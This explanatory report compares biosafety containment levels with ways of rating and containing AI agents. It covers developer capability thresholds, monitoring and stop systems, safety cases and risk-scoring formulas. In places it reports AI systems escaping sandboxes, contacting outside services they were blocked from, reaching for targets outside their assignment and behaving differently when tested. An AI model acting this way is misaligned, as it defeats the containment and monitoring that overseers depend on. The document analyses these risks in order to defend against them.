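CDC at first gave antibiotics to about 75 staff and monitored them, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. Nobody had fallen ill by 10 July. The samples that left BSL-3 had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, compared with 10 minutes for those on the plate, and CDC judged it extremely unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax. In a later test, four of 50,000 spores survived the 24-hour treatment. The scientist's assumption was nearly right, but it should have been tested before the samples left BSL-3.

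CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written study plan reviewed and approved by senior staff. It also found that the laboratory had no need for dangerous anthrax. The supervisor had chosen virulent strains in case harmless ones gave different results, but the machine could not tell strains of one species apart. WHO's strategies for reducing risk include replacing the hazard, and the same approach suits agents. A test that uses fake passwords and a copy of the database needs less containment than one that uses the real passwords and database.

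The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out anthrax DNA that it wrongly believed to be free of live bacteria. It then introduced new checks and required the lead scientist's signature, but only for DNA. The 2014 samples were protein extracts, so staff didn't follow those procedures. Similarly, if an agent leaks information through its email tool and the company responds with a rule about email, it may be just as unprepared for a leak through the agent's calendar.

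### SARS in Beijing, 2004

The Beijing accident was far worse. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) relayed a Chinese report of nine cases and one death from SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus. Two of the patients were graduate students at China's National Institute of Virology. Liang, Zhao and colleagues count 11 cases in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2006), because investigators later found antibodies in two more laboratory workers who had fallen ill in February.

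Neither student had entered the institute's BSL-3 laboratory that year, and one was studying a different virus. But staff had treated SARS virus at BSL-3 to inactivate it and then used it in an ordinary laboratory, assuming it was harmless. Nobody had evaluated the method or tested each batch. The investigators, a panel of Chinese experts supported by WHO, concluded that this material was the most likely source of the outbreak.

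One student developed a fever on 25 March, but doctors didn't diagnose SARS until late April. By then she had infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to five more people. Health officials quarantined 747 contacts in Beijing and 115 in Anhui province.

In both cities, the organism left strong containment because someone had declared it inactivated and nobody had adequately tested the claim. The Beijing case also shows that the harm can fall on people who had no part in the decision and no reason to take precautions. Two accidents can't show how often laboratories choose the wrong level. But CDC knew of four other incidents in its own laboratories over the previous decade, and in two of them staff had also sent out material they wrongly believed was inactivated.

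Operators of AI agents rely on similar declarations. Someone says that a database is only a copy, that a set of files contains no working passwords, or that a practice network has no route to the internet, and the task goes into a weaker containment tier. After 2014, CDC decided to require its laboratories to confirm inactivation by a proven method and send written evidence with the material, and to require the receiving laboratory to check again. The sixth edition of BMBL added an appendix on inactivation and verification. An operator can likewise test the network's isolation and try the passwords before the run, and have someone who did not set up the task repeat the checks.

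### Where the comparison fails

A successful test of a barrier is weaker evidence that the barrier will contain an AI agent than that it will contain a pathogen, because an agent can plan. An agent that meets an obstacle can try something else, and more computing time made models better at escaping in the AI Security Institute's tests. Pathogens evolve, and some become resistant to drugs, but a tuberculosis bacterium cannot search a laboratory for weaknesses or work out how to get through a filter.

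An agent can also infer things about its surroundings, as one did when it identified the institute from inside a closed sandbox. If a model can tell a test from real work, it may behave differently in the two, so even a long record of good behaviour in tests can mislead. Viruses don't behave differently when they are being inspected, and biology has no real counterpart to prompt injection.

New tools change an agent's hazard immediately. WHO tells laboratories to repeat a risk assessment when staff, procedures or equipment change, and says that a yearly review is otherwise usually enough. An agent that could only read files in the morning may be able to send email by the afternoon because someone connected another service. The rule about reassessing after a change also suits agents, but a yearly review is too infrequent for them.

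Biologists also have better data on how likely harm is. They can look up the dose that causes infection, how a disease spreads and how well treatments work, and they have decades of laboratory accidents to learn from. Nobody has comparable figures for an agent whose model is a few months old. Possible damage, however, is sometimes easier to estimate for an agent. An operator can often list the records an agent has permission to change, but no one can list the people an escaped virus might infect. Operators can also stop an agent, log its actions and test a job with fake data, so they can gather evidence about a particular task more cheaply and safely than a laboratory can.

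The main difference is the purpose of containment. An experiment with Ebola can succeed without the virus ever leaving the lab, but many agents, like the one that migrates a database, are useful only if their work has effects outside the sandbox, so no biosafety level fits them. They are more like clinical trials in which doctors deliberately give patients a modified virus. Containment can't remove the risk in these trials, so someone has to approve the release itself. NIH's draft would keep committee approval for trials of products that can spread from the patient, multiply, or insert themselves into the patient's DNA.

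### Applying the levels to agents

Given these differences, biosafety's lessons about how people should manage risk apply best to AI agents. A second person can check a risk estimate, and a company can demand proof before it weakens containment, whether the danger comes from a bacterium or from software. The lessons about barriers apply less well, because biosafety barriers are designed to hold organisms that do not look for a way out.

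Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, the best-known borrowing from biosafety, are loosely modelled on the four biosafety levels but start from what a model can do, much as a risk group starts from the organism. Syed and colleagues' four task tiers partly repeat the mistake WHO was trying to correct. They put the whole field of healthcare in the top tier, although an agent that sends appointment reminders and one that changes prescriptions carry very different risks. Liu and colleagues' framework is closer to WHO's approach because it grades the model together with its tools and setting.

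WHO's three sets of measures would suit three of the four example jobs. Core requirements would be enough for the agent that summarises public documents. The bug-fixer would need heightened measures for its particular dangers. The hacking test would need maximum containment, and some versions of it should perhaps not run at all. The fourth job, the database migration, needs the kind of approval a clinical trial gets, from someone who has seen a rehearsal on a copy, knows that the backup works, and has the authority to accept the remaining risk.

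## How do AI developers' capability thresholds decide containment?

A developer that sets a capability threshold promises to apply particular safeguards if a new model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers often call this promise an if-then commitment.

To set a capability threshold, a developer picks a severe harm, describes the ability that would make it much more likely, tests for that ability, and decides in advance how to respond if a model has it. The tests take effort, because a model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a better one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. Seven cover drawing out a model's full abilities, nine cover how often to test, and eight describe conditions for halting development.

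With if-then commitments, developers don't have to guard against abilities that no model yet has. But tests seldom show clearly whether a model has such an ability, so developers also need a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 each had to act on a model when they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

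In the 2025 version of the policy, one threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The ASL-3 safeguards made it harder for users to get that help from the model and harder for anyone to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

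In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold but, unlike with every earlier model, it couldn't rule this out. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at ASL-2. Anthropic also said it might loosen the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This approach resembles the US biosafety advice on organisms whose risk is unclear.

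Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, publishing version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and reaching version 3.4 by 8 July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the ASLs in an appendix of notes. The main text consists of safety recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic, and rules for its Risk Reports and their outside review. Some of the new commitments don't depend on a threshold. For instance, Anthropic says it will check a representative sample of its training data against its published principles for Claude and describe the process in its Risk Reports.

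Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. The levels were easier for outsiders to check than the reports, because each numbered level came with a list of safeguards that Anthropic either had in place or didn't. A report can cover more, including how the company uses a model internally, but it leaves more to its writers' judgement.

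### High, Critical and Google's levels

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and later reduced its capability levels to two, High and Critical, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. The framework applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

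OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High capability threshold before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Only the Critical threshold therefore requires containment inside the company.

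OpenAI also lists abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track with thresholds, including agents undermining safeguards, copying themselves without help, and deliberately doing badly on tests. These matter to anyone who runs an agent in a sandbox, because an agent that hides its abilities during a test could end up in a containment tier that is too weak, and one that is good at undermining safeguards could escape even strong containment.

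Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The newest listed is version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), dated 17 April. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas of risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes this addition and a stricter security standard.

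### From customers and thieves to the company's own systems

Developers first used these thresholds mainly to prevent misuse after release and theft of the weights. Preventing these is not quite the same as containing an agent. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about weapons doesn't limit which files an agent can change. Security around the weights is meant to keep thieves out, but some measures also help contain an agent. As part of ASL-3, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. Because the weights are very large, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft by a person or an agent.

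More recently, developers have begun to apply thresholds to their own research systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model that is very good at hacking could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it, or the model could take unauthorised actions by itself. The second danger exists during development as well as after release.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed this gap. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, about the size of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI had rated Sol as High. If the research model was also High, the framework required no safeguards for it during development, and the requirement to add them before release would never have applied. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards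 then on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

### Why a threshold doesn't settle a task's tier

A capability threshold is a poor guide to the risk of ordinary jobs, because developers set thresholds for catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent migrating a company's database could bankrupt the company without causing harm on that scale. An agent whose model is below every threshold might therefore still need tight permissions.

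Thresholds also measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. OpenAI built a test based on the July break-in, with very hard hacking tasks and tempting targets outside the assignment. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs. Astra, a newer model that is much better at hacking, never tried. A scheme based only on ability would put Astra in a higher tier than Sol, although Sol misbehaved far more often in this test.

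OpenAI still has good reason to contain Astra more tightly. The test is some evidence that a failure is less likely, but it covered one kind of temptation, OpenAI designed it after the event, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A failure by Astra could also do much more damage, which is what the threshold concerns.

A model's tools can also change what it is able to do. OpenAI describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Some of Astra's published scores come from a less restricted version for approved security professionals.

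### OpenAI's August rules

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. A model meets this threshold if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, without human help
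- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, before confirming on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

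Between those dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out rules for the company's research systems. The rules depend on both the model's capability and the type of work. The strictest security applies to all work with Astra or models built for cybersecurity, and to cybersecurity work with any model. A separate rule requires monitoring of models at least as capable as Sol when they use tools during tests or reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. For Astra, monitoring covers all tool use.

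| Model | Work | Strictest security? | Monitoring required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than Sol | Not cybersecurity | No | No |
| Weaker than Sol | Cybersecurity | Yes | No |
| Sol or stronger, except Astra | Not cybersecurity | No | In training and tests with tools |
| Sol or stronger, except Astra | Cybersecurity | Yes | In training and tests with tools |
| Built for cybersecurity | Any | Yes | Depends on its capability |
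| Astra | Any | Yes | Whenever it uses tools |

A sandbox can still be restricted when the third column has a "no". OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written or other untrusted code. It has designed its network controls so that compromising one job or service isn't enough to reach the internet.

Under OpenAI's August rules, either a dangerous model or a dangerous kind of work is enough to require the strictest security, much as a single top score is enough in Liu and colleagues' scheme. The July break-in shows why OpenAI needs both conditions. The model was much weaker than Astra, but those rules would still have required the strictest security because the break-in happened during a cybersecurity test.

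The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the unit of text a model produces) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more capable automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, and alert staff if they find a likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they don't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

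A company that copied these rules for everyday work would probably over-contain an Astra agent that summarises public documents. It would also under-contain a database migration by a weaker model, because the migration would trigger neither the cybersecurity condition nor the monitoring. OpenAI wrote the rules for research, where such migrations are presumably rare. Other organisations would need to add a condition based on the damage an agent could do with its permissions.

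Tasks unrelated to hacking can also lead to a breach. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to prevent this. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin.

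### Safety cases

Eight days later OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

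A safety case has to show that a specific model, with specific safeguards, is safe enough in a specific environment. That is much closer to an operator's choice of isolation tier than the result of a threshold test, which can show that a model is dangerous. The safety case for the hacking test would rely mostly on the barriers and the monitoring, while the one for the migration would rely on the rehearsal, the backup and the narrow permissions.

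OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, that the documents must cover training for good behaviour, containment and monitoring. The developers should harden the sandbox and the systems beneath it, attack both continuously to find weaknesses, and keep records of the agents' work that nobody can alter. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

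Another member of the team then writes a dissent, giving any weaknesses they find in the argument and their own estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if a problem later undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

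The written dissent is a good idea that other organisations could easily copy. A team that has spent months preparing a run tends to interpret its own evidence favourably, and a colleague whose job is to object has a reason to scrutinise it. But that colleague works for the same company, and often for the same managers, so the dissent does not replace an outside view.

The guidelines also call for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an important alert in time. This wouldn't have shortened the September breach, because a person began reviewing that alert within three minutes, and the delay came between seeing the problem and stopping the work.

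### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, addresses that delay. It describes three stages in a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company has to review both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

Containment is strictest in research. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI puts three barriers around training runs: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and alerts security staff.

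A central service called Control Room can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the systems that run the model, so researchers don't each have to build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, research jobs using the most advanced models stop too. Anthropic redesigned Cowork to avoid a similar stoppage, but there is a much stronger reason to accept one when a research model is running unsupervised.

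OpenAI gives three reasons for being strictest at this stage. The models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, and once used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

During internal deployment, OpenAI staff use the model for real work outside the research sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests how easily people can monitor the model and how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of real coding work. Once the model is deployed, OpenAI relies mainly on its good behaviour, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring of everything it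 does. The company generally expects staff who use its coding agent to use a reviewing program that sends risky actions back to them.

Releasing a model brings more users, some of whom will try to misuse it. OpenAI adds safety tests, including outside tests for its most capable models, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. It gives its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools only to experts it has vetted.

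OpenAI's thresholds don't determine the containment tier, even for a single model inside the company, because a model can face very different containment across the three stages without any change in its abilities. The company loosens isolation as it gathers evidence that the model behaves well, which is sensible because an agent that can never touch the source code can't help to write it. But internal deployment combines weaker isolation with access to some of the company's most valuable systems, so misjudging the model's behaviour could do serious damage. Limited permissions and read-only access would suit early internal use, and the company could add more as the record of good behaviour grows.

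### Who sets the thresholds?

The usual criticism of these schemes is that companies write, apply and change the rules that bind them. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, says of Astra's rating that "'Critical' is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI." Nobody outside the company can tell whether that threshold matches another developer's. The institute also credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest. The institute is promoting its own registry as the solution. The independent analysis of Google DeepMind's framework similarly criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

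The companies' own documents support much of this. OpenAI has an internal group that recommends safeguards, but its leaders can reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee. All twelve policies that METR compared include a procedure for changing the policy, but only eight have conditions for halting development. Anthropic used its procedure to withdraw its best-known promise. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release 25 days after suspecting that the model was Critical. That may have been long enough, but OpenAI was judging its own work and had a product waiting to be released.

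OpenAI can reply that its threshold did change what it did. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. But the Hugging Face break-in had just put OpenAI under heavy pressure, so the pause is weaker evidence of how the company would act under less pressure.

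Anthropic and OpenAI both also say that voluntary promises aren't enough. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on capability and international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Such rules would suit large companies that already have safety teams, but they would also address the complaint about comparability.

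Governments have turned part of these schemes into law. GovAI notes that developers' frameworks helped to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI now keeps a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives developers a stronger reason to keep their promises, but they still choose the thresholds, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to choose looser ones.

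## How can a task's risk be turned into a tier?

Capability thresholds apply to models, so an operator still needs a way to rate the task. The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when people with different security clearances shared computers that held secrets at several levels. Officials had to decide how secure each computer needed to be, and in 1985 the department published a formula for doing so.

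### The 1985 risk index

The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) calculates a system's risk index by subtracting the clearance rating of its least-cleared user from the sensitivity rating of its most sensitive data. Both ratings run from 0 to 7. Clearance is rated 0 for none, 3 for Secret, and 7 for access to several specially restricted categories of information. Data is rated 0 for unclassified, 3 for Secret, 5 for Top Secret, and 7 for Top Secret data in several of those categories. If the clearance rating equals or exceeds the data rating, the index is normally 0.

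The index determines the lowest acceptable class of computer system. The table gives the classes for an "open" environment, where malicious code could get into the system's applications.

| Risk index | Minimum class | What the class offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 | Records what each user does |
| 1 | B1 | Labels data and controls access by label |
| 2 | B2 | Fairly resistant to penetration |
| 3 | B3 | Highly resistant to penetration |
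| 4 | A1 | Same features as B3, with a formally verified design |
| 5–7 | None | Beyond the technology of 1985 |

A companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), known as the Yellow Book, gives an example in which every user has at least a Secret clearance (3) and the system holds Top Secret data (5). The index is 5 minus 3, or 2, so the department needs a B2 system.

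Class A1 has the same features as B3, but designers must also use formal methods to show that the system does what its specification requires. An operator could define the top isolation tier for agents in the same way, by requiring more proof that the barriers work in addition to more barriers.

No class was good enough for a system that scored 5, 6 or 7 on the index. For instance, a system that held Top Secret data and had uncleared users scored 5, so it had to rely partly on guards, vetting or procedures. A table for agents could use such scores to mark tasks that an operator should change or refuse.

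The definition of a "user" suits agents well because it includes people who never log in but supply input, or receive output, that nobody reliably reviews. Anyone who can publish a web page that an agent reads is therefore an uncleared user of the agent, and could attack it through prompt injection. Unreviewed output also raises the index. In another of the Yellow Book's examples, a system holds Secret data and its users have Confidential clearances, so the index is 1. The index rises to 3 if uncleared people receive the system's reports without a review.

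The formula leaves out how important the system's work is and how serious the threat is. The DoD Computer Security Center used only the two ratings because it could apply them uniformly. Managers could still require a higher class for other reasons, such as a large number of users with low clearances.

Two government computer scientists, Landwehr and Lubbes, thought this was too simple. In *Determining Security Requirements for Complex Systems with the Orange Book*, also from 1985, they added ratings from 1 to 3 for the user's equipment, the connection, and what the system lets the user do. For the last rating, a system that only displays information scores 1, one that handles fixed transactions scores 2, and one that lets the user write programs scores 3. An agent with a shell would score 3, and one that can only book meetings would score 2. Landwehr and Lubbes usually summed the three ratings,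 then used the total and the clearance gap to look up the required class.

### FIPS 199 and the highest category

US federal agencies other than those running national security systems use NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. It rates the harm that would follow from three kinds of failure:

- a loss of **confidentiality**, when someone sees information they shouldn't
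- a loss of **integrity**, when someone wrongly changes or destroys information
- a loss of **availability**, when people can't use the information or the system.

An agency rates potential harm as low if it would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic, which includes deaths. It rates each type of information on a system for three kinds of failure, then takes the highest rating for each kind. In one example, a purchasing system holds contract information rated moderate, moderate and low, and routine records rated low on all three. The whole system is therefore rated moderate, moderate and low.

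A second standard, FIPS 200, reduces these to one overall level by taking the highest of the three. *Selecting Security Control Baselines*, part of NIST's catalogue of security controls, describes how agencies use that level to choose their initial safeguards. CNSS (2014), the committee that sets rules for US national security systems, declined to adopt the single overall level, so a system keeps its three separate ratings. Keeping them separate takes more work but preserves useful information. For example, a public timetable may need strong protection against tampering and none against being read, and a single "high" rating would hide that difference.

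FIPS 199 rates only the harm, and NIST tells agencies to consider threats and weaknesses separately. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, a NIST bulletin (Radack, 2004), describes the rating as a starting point. The agency then adjusts its safeguards for local threats and costs, and an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Both of these government schemes would underrate the hacking test. The test uses no valuable data, so it would score 0 on the 1985 index and low under FIPS 199. The schemes were designed to protect the information inside a system, but the danger in this test lies outside the system.

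### A score for agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for banks that use agents. They published it in July. The formula is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

- **I** is impact, from 1 for an agent that only looks things up to 10 for one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without a person's confirmation.
- **A** is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions.
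- **T** is tool risk. Each tool adds 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The total cannot exceed 20.

The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. An agent that scores at least 28.5 (75% of the maximum) is in Tier 1, the riskiest. One that scores below 15.2 (40%) is in Tier 3, and the rest are in Tier 2. Liu and colleagues number their tiers in the opposite order, so a company using both schemes would need to specify which "Tier 1" it means.

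The next table gives scores for the four example jobs. All four have an autonomy of 4, on the assumption that the agent refers unusual cases to a person but nobody reviews routine actions. The impact ratings are judgements, and another assessor might reasonably choose different ones.

| Job | Impact | Autonomy | Tool risk | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise public documents | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3 |
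| Fix a bug | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 14.6 | 3 |
| Migrate a database | 10 | 4 | 10.5 | 28.2 | 2 |
| Test hacking ability, if the sandbox holds | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Test hacking ability, if it might not | 10 | 4 | 7.5 | 27.0 | 2 |

The migration's tool risk, for example, comes from reading its scripts (0.5) and making irreversible changes to two databases (5 each). The scores put the jobs in a sensible order, but none of the jobs reaches the riskiest tier, even though the migration could ruin the company. The hacking test's score more than triples if the assessor considers an escape from the sandbox. Assuming the sandbox will hold is circular, because the score is supposed to help decide how strong the sandbox should be.

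### Three weaknesses in the score

The formula depends heavily on the impact rating. Suppose an agent has four tools that make irreversible changes, enough to reach the maximum tool risk of 20, and nobody reviews its actions. If someone rates its impact as 2, the score is 0.6 × (2 × 5) + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in Tier 3, the lowest-risk tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj use the tiers to decide how thoroughly to test an agent. Tier 3 agents need only a check of their outputs, so this agent would skip the prompt injection tests that Tier 1 agents have to pass.

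Narayanan and Nagaraj partly address this problem. They require the head of the relevant business line to set the impact rating and the chief risk officer or a delegate to sign it, and their benchmarks would rate an agent that can make trades near 10. But the impact rating is still a judgement, while a program can read the agent's list of tools from its configuration. Under the formula, a mistaken impact rating can outweigh what is on that list. A minimum tier for any agent that can make irreversible changes would fix this.

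Autonomy causes a similar problem. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and the score can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so every such agent is in Tier 3, whatever it can do. The migration's score falls from 28.2 to 10.2. The lower score might be fair if the person checks each step carefully, but Claude Code's users often didn't. The score would fall by the same amount if people approved actions out of habit.

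The limit on tool risk stops a large number of harmless tools from dominating the score, but it can also give harmless and dangerous sets of tools the same tool risk. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. If they added its tool risk without the limit to the product of impact and autonomy, it would score 32, which they say would wrongly rank it near the top tier. With the formula it scores 9.2. However, its tool risk is 20, the same as that of an agent with four tools for making irreversible payments.

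Narayanan and Nagaraj also prove that tool risk contributes at most 8 points, which isn't enough to reach Tier 2 without some contribution from impact and autonomy. They describe this as proof that a larger number of tools can never by itself raise an agent's tier, but near a boundary it can. If the operator gives the migration agent two more read-only tools, such as internal dashboards, its score rises from 28.2 to 28.6 and it moves into Tier 1, although the migration is no more dangerous than before.

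### The worst factor decides

Liu and colleagues' TrustX ARC framework avoids this sort of arithmetic. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any of the twelve dimensions or has full autonomy. The other dimensions include how far an agent's decisions reach, whether it remembers earlier sessions, whether it controls other agents and how many ways data can leave.

The framework also calculates an average score, but the average never affects the tier. An agent is low-risk only if every dimension scores 1, and medium-risk if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. The average can't reach 1.5 unless some dimension scores 2 or more.

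Liu and colleagues apply the framework to seven typical kinds of agent and rate four high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. Even a programming tool that only suggests the next few words of code is medium-risk, because it remembers the session and may read confidential code. Few agents can be low-risk, because any agent that acts without a person's approval for every step scores at least 2 on autonomy.

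Adding dimensions also pushes more agents into the top tier, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose each of the twelve dimensions has a 10% chance of being a 3, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is a 3 is then 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that this is too restrictive. They accept that it may discourage useful tools, such as the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its risks. They reply that flagging a serious risk early gives developers time to build safeguards. This is a persuasive reason to look closely at a flagged agent, but a weaker reason to give every flagged agent the strongest isolation, because the drawbacks of isolation vary greatly from job to job.

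A worst-factor rule also fails if someone misses the worst factor. Liu and colleagues rate their example of an agent that makes purchases and payments as medium-risk, with a total only one point above the code-suggestion tool's. They score its authority to act as 1, the rubric's score for agents that can only read or advise. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3. If the agent can make payments by itself, correcting that one score moves it to the top tier.

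### Consequence alone

Syed and colleagues' four tiers depend only on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Anyone who knows the job can apply this rule in a few seconds. The assessor also doesn't have to guess how likely a failure is, which is especially hard with a new model.

The drawback is that safeguards don't lower a task's tier. A migration that the operator has rehearsed on a copy gets the same tier as one that the agent attempts for the first time on live records, so the operator has less reason to rehearse. Syed and colleagues worry mainly about the opposite mistake, in which a company applies safeguards designed for a harmless use to a dangerous one.

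The five schemes produce quite different results for the same four jobs. Some entries depend on how the assessor reads the rules, and the 1985 index applies to agents only if read somewhat loosely.

| Job | 1985 index | FIPS 199, highest rating | Narayanan and Nagaraj | Liu and colleagues | Syed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise public documents | 0 | Low | Lowest of three | Medium | Low |
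| Fix a bug | 1 | Moderate | Lowest of three | Medium, or high if package sites count as third-party systems | High |
| Migrate a database | 0 | High | Middle of three | High | Critical |
| Test hacking ability | 0 | Low | Lowest or middle | Medium, or high if escape counts | Critical if escape counts |

The migration scores 0 on the 1985 index because the staff who run it are entitled to see the data. The index measures how far users fall short of the trust the data requires, so it doesn't include the migration's only risk, the chance of a serious mistake.

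Only the two government schemes lead to a set of technical safeguards. Narayanan and Nagaraj's tiers determine which tests to run, and Liu and colleagues' tiers determine controls such as audit logs, a kill switch or approval by the board. A company that adopts either of these last two schemes still has to decide which sandbox to use for each tier.

### What goes wrong when people multiply ratings

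Impact and autonomy are ordinal ratings, meaning that the numbers give an order but not a distance. An impact of 10 is worse than an impact of 5, but multiplying the ratings also treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown.

For instance, an agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4 has a product of 20, and so does an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2. The first might give advice that a senior manager acts on, while the second might make trades that go through unless a person objects in time. They are equally risky only if the numbers happen to match the real sizes of the dangers.

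Companies have long had the same problem with risk matrices, tables that combine a rating for likelihood with one for severity. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can put very different risks in the same box, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

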